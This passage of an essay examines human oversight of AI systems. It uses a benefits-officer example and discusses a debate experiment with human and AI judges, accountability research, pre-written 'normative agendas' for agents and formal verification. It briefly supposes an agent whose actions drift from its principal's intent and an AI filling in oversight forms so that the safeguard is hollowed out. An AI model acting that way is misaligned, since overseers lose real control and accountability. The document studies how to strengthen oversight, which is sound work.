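Dropping those targets would probably matter most to the officer, because no change to her screen will let her read a medical file in two minutes. Mitchell and colleagues drew the list from research on automation, psychology and software design, and they haven't tested the measures together on people who supervise AI agents. They also report early evidence that users tend to dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so an employer may have to impose the measures on reluctant staff.

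### Two AIs and a human judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. They hoped each system would expose the weak points in the other's case, so that the judge could reach the right answer to a question too hard for the judge to settle alone. The proposal addresses one-sided persuasion, where AI now beats professional canvassers.

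Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested the idea on 507 members of the public. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it concentrated on exploratory research. They balanced the groups so that about half of the participants started with a true general belief about their subject and half with a false one, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

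Each person chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. A comparison group instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement.

| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
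| Read a debate, then settled it by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with more weight for confident people | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debates helped, with statistically significant improvements in all three debate rows. A single adviser made people more confident but not more accurate. Discussing the question after reading the debate did not improve accuracy further, as 63.0% of people in the discussion groups were right after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion.

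The main result, a 16-point gain in accuracy, is less impressive than it sounds because people who read debates alone began below 50%. More than half of their gain only brought them up to the accuracy expected from guessing. They finished about nine points ahead of people who had questioned one adviser, but with roughly 100 people in each condition, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Adding people who read a debate before discussing it makes the pool larger and gives a firmer estimate of 61.3% accuracy after debate. Among the roughly one quarter of that pool who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right.

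Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be chance. One small open model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges true or false beliefs and had them deliberate in panels. In panels of three copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave in 25.8% of the time when they were right and 17.7% of the time when they were wrong. In panels of different models with different assigned personas, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were wrong. An employer that replaced a human judge with several copies of one model might therefore get agreement without better decisions.

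But the leading AI judges were far more accurate than the people, both before and after the debates. They had probably learned many of the facts in training. So although the study shows that debate is useful to human judges, it doesn't show that humans are the best judges available.

All these questions had a set answer, though the researchers wrote the statements and no subject experts checked them. A borderline benefits claim has no set answer, but it involves facts, and the result may well carry over to those. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The officer who has read only a letter lacks nearly all the information in the file, and an AI arguing for the warehouse worker would have a reason to point out that the hospital cancelled his appointments.

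The result applies less easily to the choice between a strict and a generous reading of the rules. Accuracy has no meaning in that choice, so a debate could succeed only by ensuring that the officer knows both readings and chooses for reasons she can defend. She might instead choose whichever side argued better. An agency could test this by giving the stronger AI model to the generous side in a random half of cases. If officers approved more of those cases, they would be deferring to the better debater instead of to a single AI.

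Debate is also slow for office work. The debates in the study could run to 600 words, which takes about two and a half minutes to read, while the officer has two minutes for the whole file.

### Giving reasons before there is anything to defend

More information doesn't help if people only use it to defend what they have already done. In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that having to justify oneself improves thinking under some conditions and only produces better excuses under others.

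| Condition | Encourages self-critical thought | Encourages excuses or conformity |
|---|---|---|
| When people learn they must answer | Before they form a view | After they have committed to one |
| What they know about the audience's opinion | Nothing | Which answer it wants |
| What the audience judges | How they decided | How things turned out |

The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for an explanation. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to shift their views towards it, and those who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending the commitment. Extra thought doesn't always improve a decision, because people who expect to justify themselves may give weight to irrelevant details or choose whatever is easiest to defend.

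An appeal tribunal meets some of these conditions, but it usually hears from the officer long after she has signed. She also knows that her manager will question her if she departs from the AI's recommendation, so she knows her audience's view. The studies in the review predate today's AI, and their participants had to think of their own excuses. An officer can now find an excuse already written in the letter, which probably makes accountability after the decision even less useful than it was in 1999.

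*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes asking for reasons earlier. Its main example is a research-group leader whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour. She can't approve every reply without losing the benefit of having an agent. Monthly summaries would be too coarse, because each action can look sensible even when she would reject the pattern. For example, the agent might have a good reason each time it declines a meeting, yet mostly decline students, because students tend to ask at short notice.

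She therefore writes a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values and commitments it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Later, she compares the agent's pattern of actions with the agenda and revises the agenda. If she finds that students have lost out, she learns that she cared more about supervising them than her instructions showed.

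The director of the benefits agency could write such an agenda too. She might write that the benefit exists to keep ill people out of poverty, that the AI may approve claims but not refuse them, and that a missed appointment counts against claimants only if they chose to miss it. She might also require a person to investigate if the refusal rate for any medical condition rises by more than five percentage points. When the warehouse worker asks why the agency treated his appointments as it did, she can give him a reason she wrote down before anyone refused his claim.

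Under the proposal, who must answer when something goes wrong depends on the cause. If the agenda was careless or nobody compared it with the results, whoever wrote it may deserve blame. If the agenda was sound but the system didn't follow it, the company that supplied the system must answer. If everybody did their job and someone was still harmed, the person who wrote the agenda isn't at fault but still owes an explanation, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. The paper calls this "strict moral answerability". It could give the warehouse worker somebody to question even when nobody is to blame, though an angry minister might ignore the distinction and dismiss the director anyway.

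This account is philosophical, and its claims about better oversight still need to be tested in experiments. It covers one person supervising one or more agents and leaves supervision by institutions for later work, so the agency would need an extended version. The paper acknowledges that agendas and inspection records can turn into "oversight theatre", and that supervision takes regular time and attention. If a high-risk system can't meet the conditions, the paper recommends postponing the system's use instead of relaxing the conditions.

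A more immediate weakness is that the director can ask an AI to write the agenda and may then sign it the way the officer signs letters. Early reasons are better evidence of human thought than late ones only if she has compared alternatives. A tribunal could test that by asking what she rejected and why.

### Claims that don't need a persuasive argument

For some claims, people don't need to judge arguments. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting machines verify whatever doesn't require judgement, so that reviewers can focus on the rest. Formal verification is the strictest way to do this for software. An author states a property that a program should have and supplies a proof, which another program checks step by step, as Lean does for mathematics.

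A single proof can cover every possible input to a function, even when there are too many to test. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

Proofs of this kind used to take too much work for most software. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI could make them much less work, since it already writes very long proofs in Lean for mathematics. Users could rely on the proof checker, so they wouldn't have to trust the AI or find its explanations convincing.

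People would still have to know what the AI had proved. Suppose it proves that a program never crashes from a memory error as long as its input stays below a certain size. The proof would be valuable, since attackers often exploit memory errors, but it wouldn't cover larger inputs or show that the program does what its users want.

The benefits agency could use the same method. It might require that two files that differ only in their appointment records always get the same recommendation. That would be very hard to prove about a large AI model, but the agency could instead prove that its software removes the appointment records before the file reaches the model. This would give the officer a guarantee that no letter could, although a doctor's notes in the file might still mention a missed visit.

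Someone has to think of that requirement first. In the example, nobody suspected that appointments mattered, so a proof about the wrong field would have given everyone false reassurance. Someone also has to choose between the strict and generous readings of "unable to work" before anyone can write a formal property that defines it. As proofs get easier to produce, more of the remaining effort goes into deciding what to prove, which is part of steering.

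### Slower work and automated safeguards

One objection is that these measures take time, and employers bought AI to save time. A firm whose staff record their own views and read debates will be slower than one whose staff click "approve". Another objection is that AI could do these jobs too. It could write the officer's first view for her, argue both sides, judge the debate, draft the director's agenda and choose which properties to prove. Mitchell and colleagues even mention "guardian agents" that would watch people for signs of poor oversight.

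The reply about time is fairly strong. An agency doesn't need to apply every measure to every claim. An officer who decides first on a random tenth of claims would spend an average of four minutes per claim, a fifth of the 20 minutes it took without AI. The agency can measure deferral with a few hundred test files, and one agenda can apply to thousands of claims. A competitor that does none of this will still be faster, so the reply works best where a regulator imposes the same rules on everyone or where there is no competitor, as with a benefits agency.

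The case for automation is harder to answer, because automation would often improve the results. If a safeguard is meant to catch false statements, an agency should use whatever catches the most. That may be a good AI judge, based on the evidence from the debate study. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that better-aligned AI will remove the need for oversight, and that approval from tired or deferential users is a poor signal for training it. Both points are true of present systems, but they would be weaker objections if AI became reliable enough.

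A better reply is that an AI can complete these safeguards without achieving their purpose. The officer is asked to record a first view to ensure that she has one. If an AI fills in the form, the record is complete but she still has no view. Likewise, an agenda doesn't serve its purpose if the director never thought about it. A more capable AI doesn't solve this, because even a flawless system would have to apply some answer to how strictly the agency should read its rules. It could infer one, perhaps correctly, from the director's past decisions or from opinion polls, but the warehouse worker would still be unable to question a person who had chosen that answer and could change it.

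This reply justifies keeping people only where somebody is owed a human choice, and giving those people enough time to make that choice, so it doesn't justify having an officer spend two minutes on every letter.
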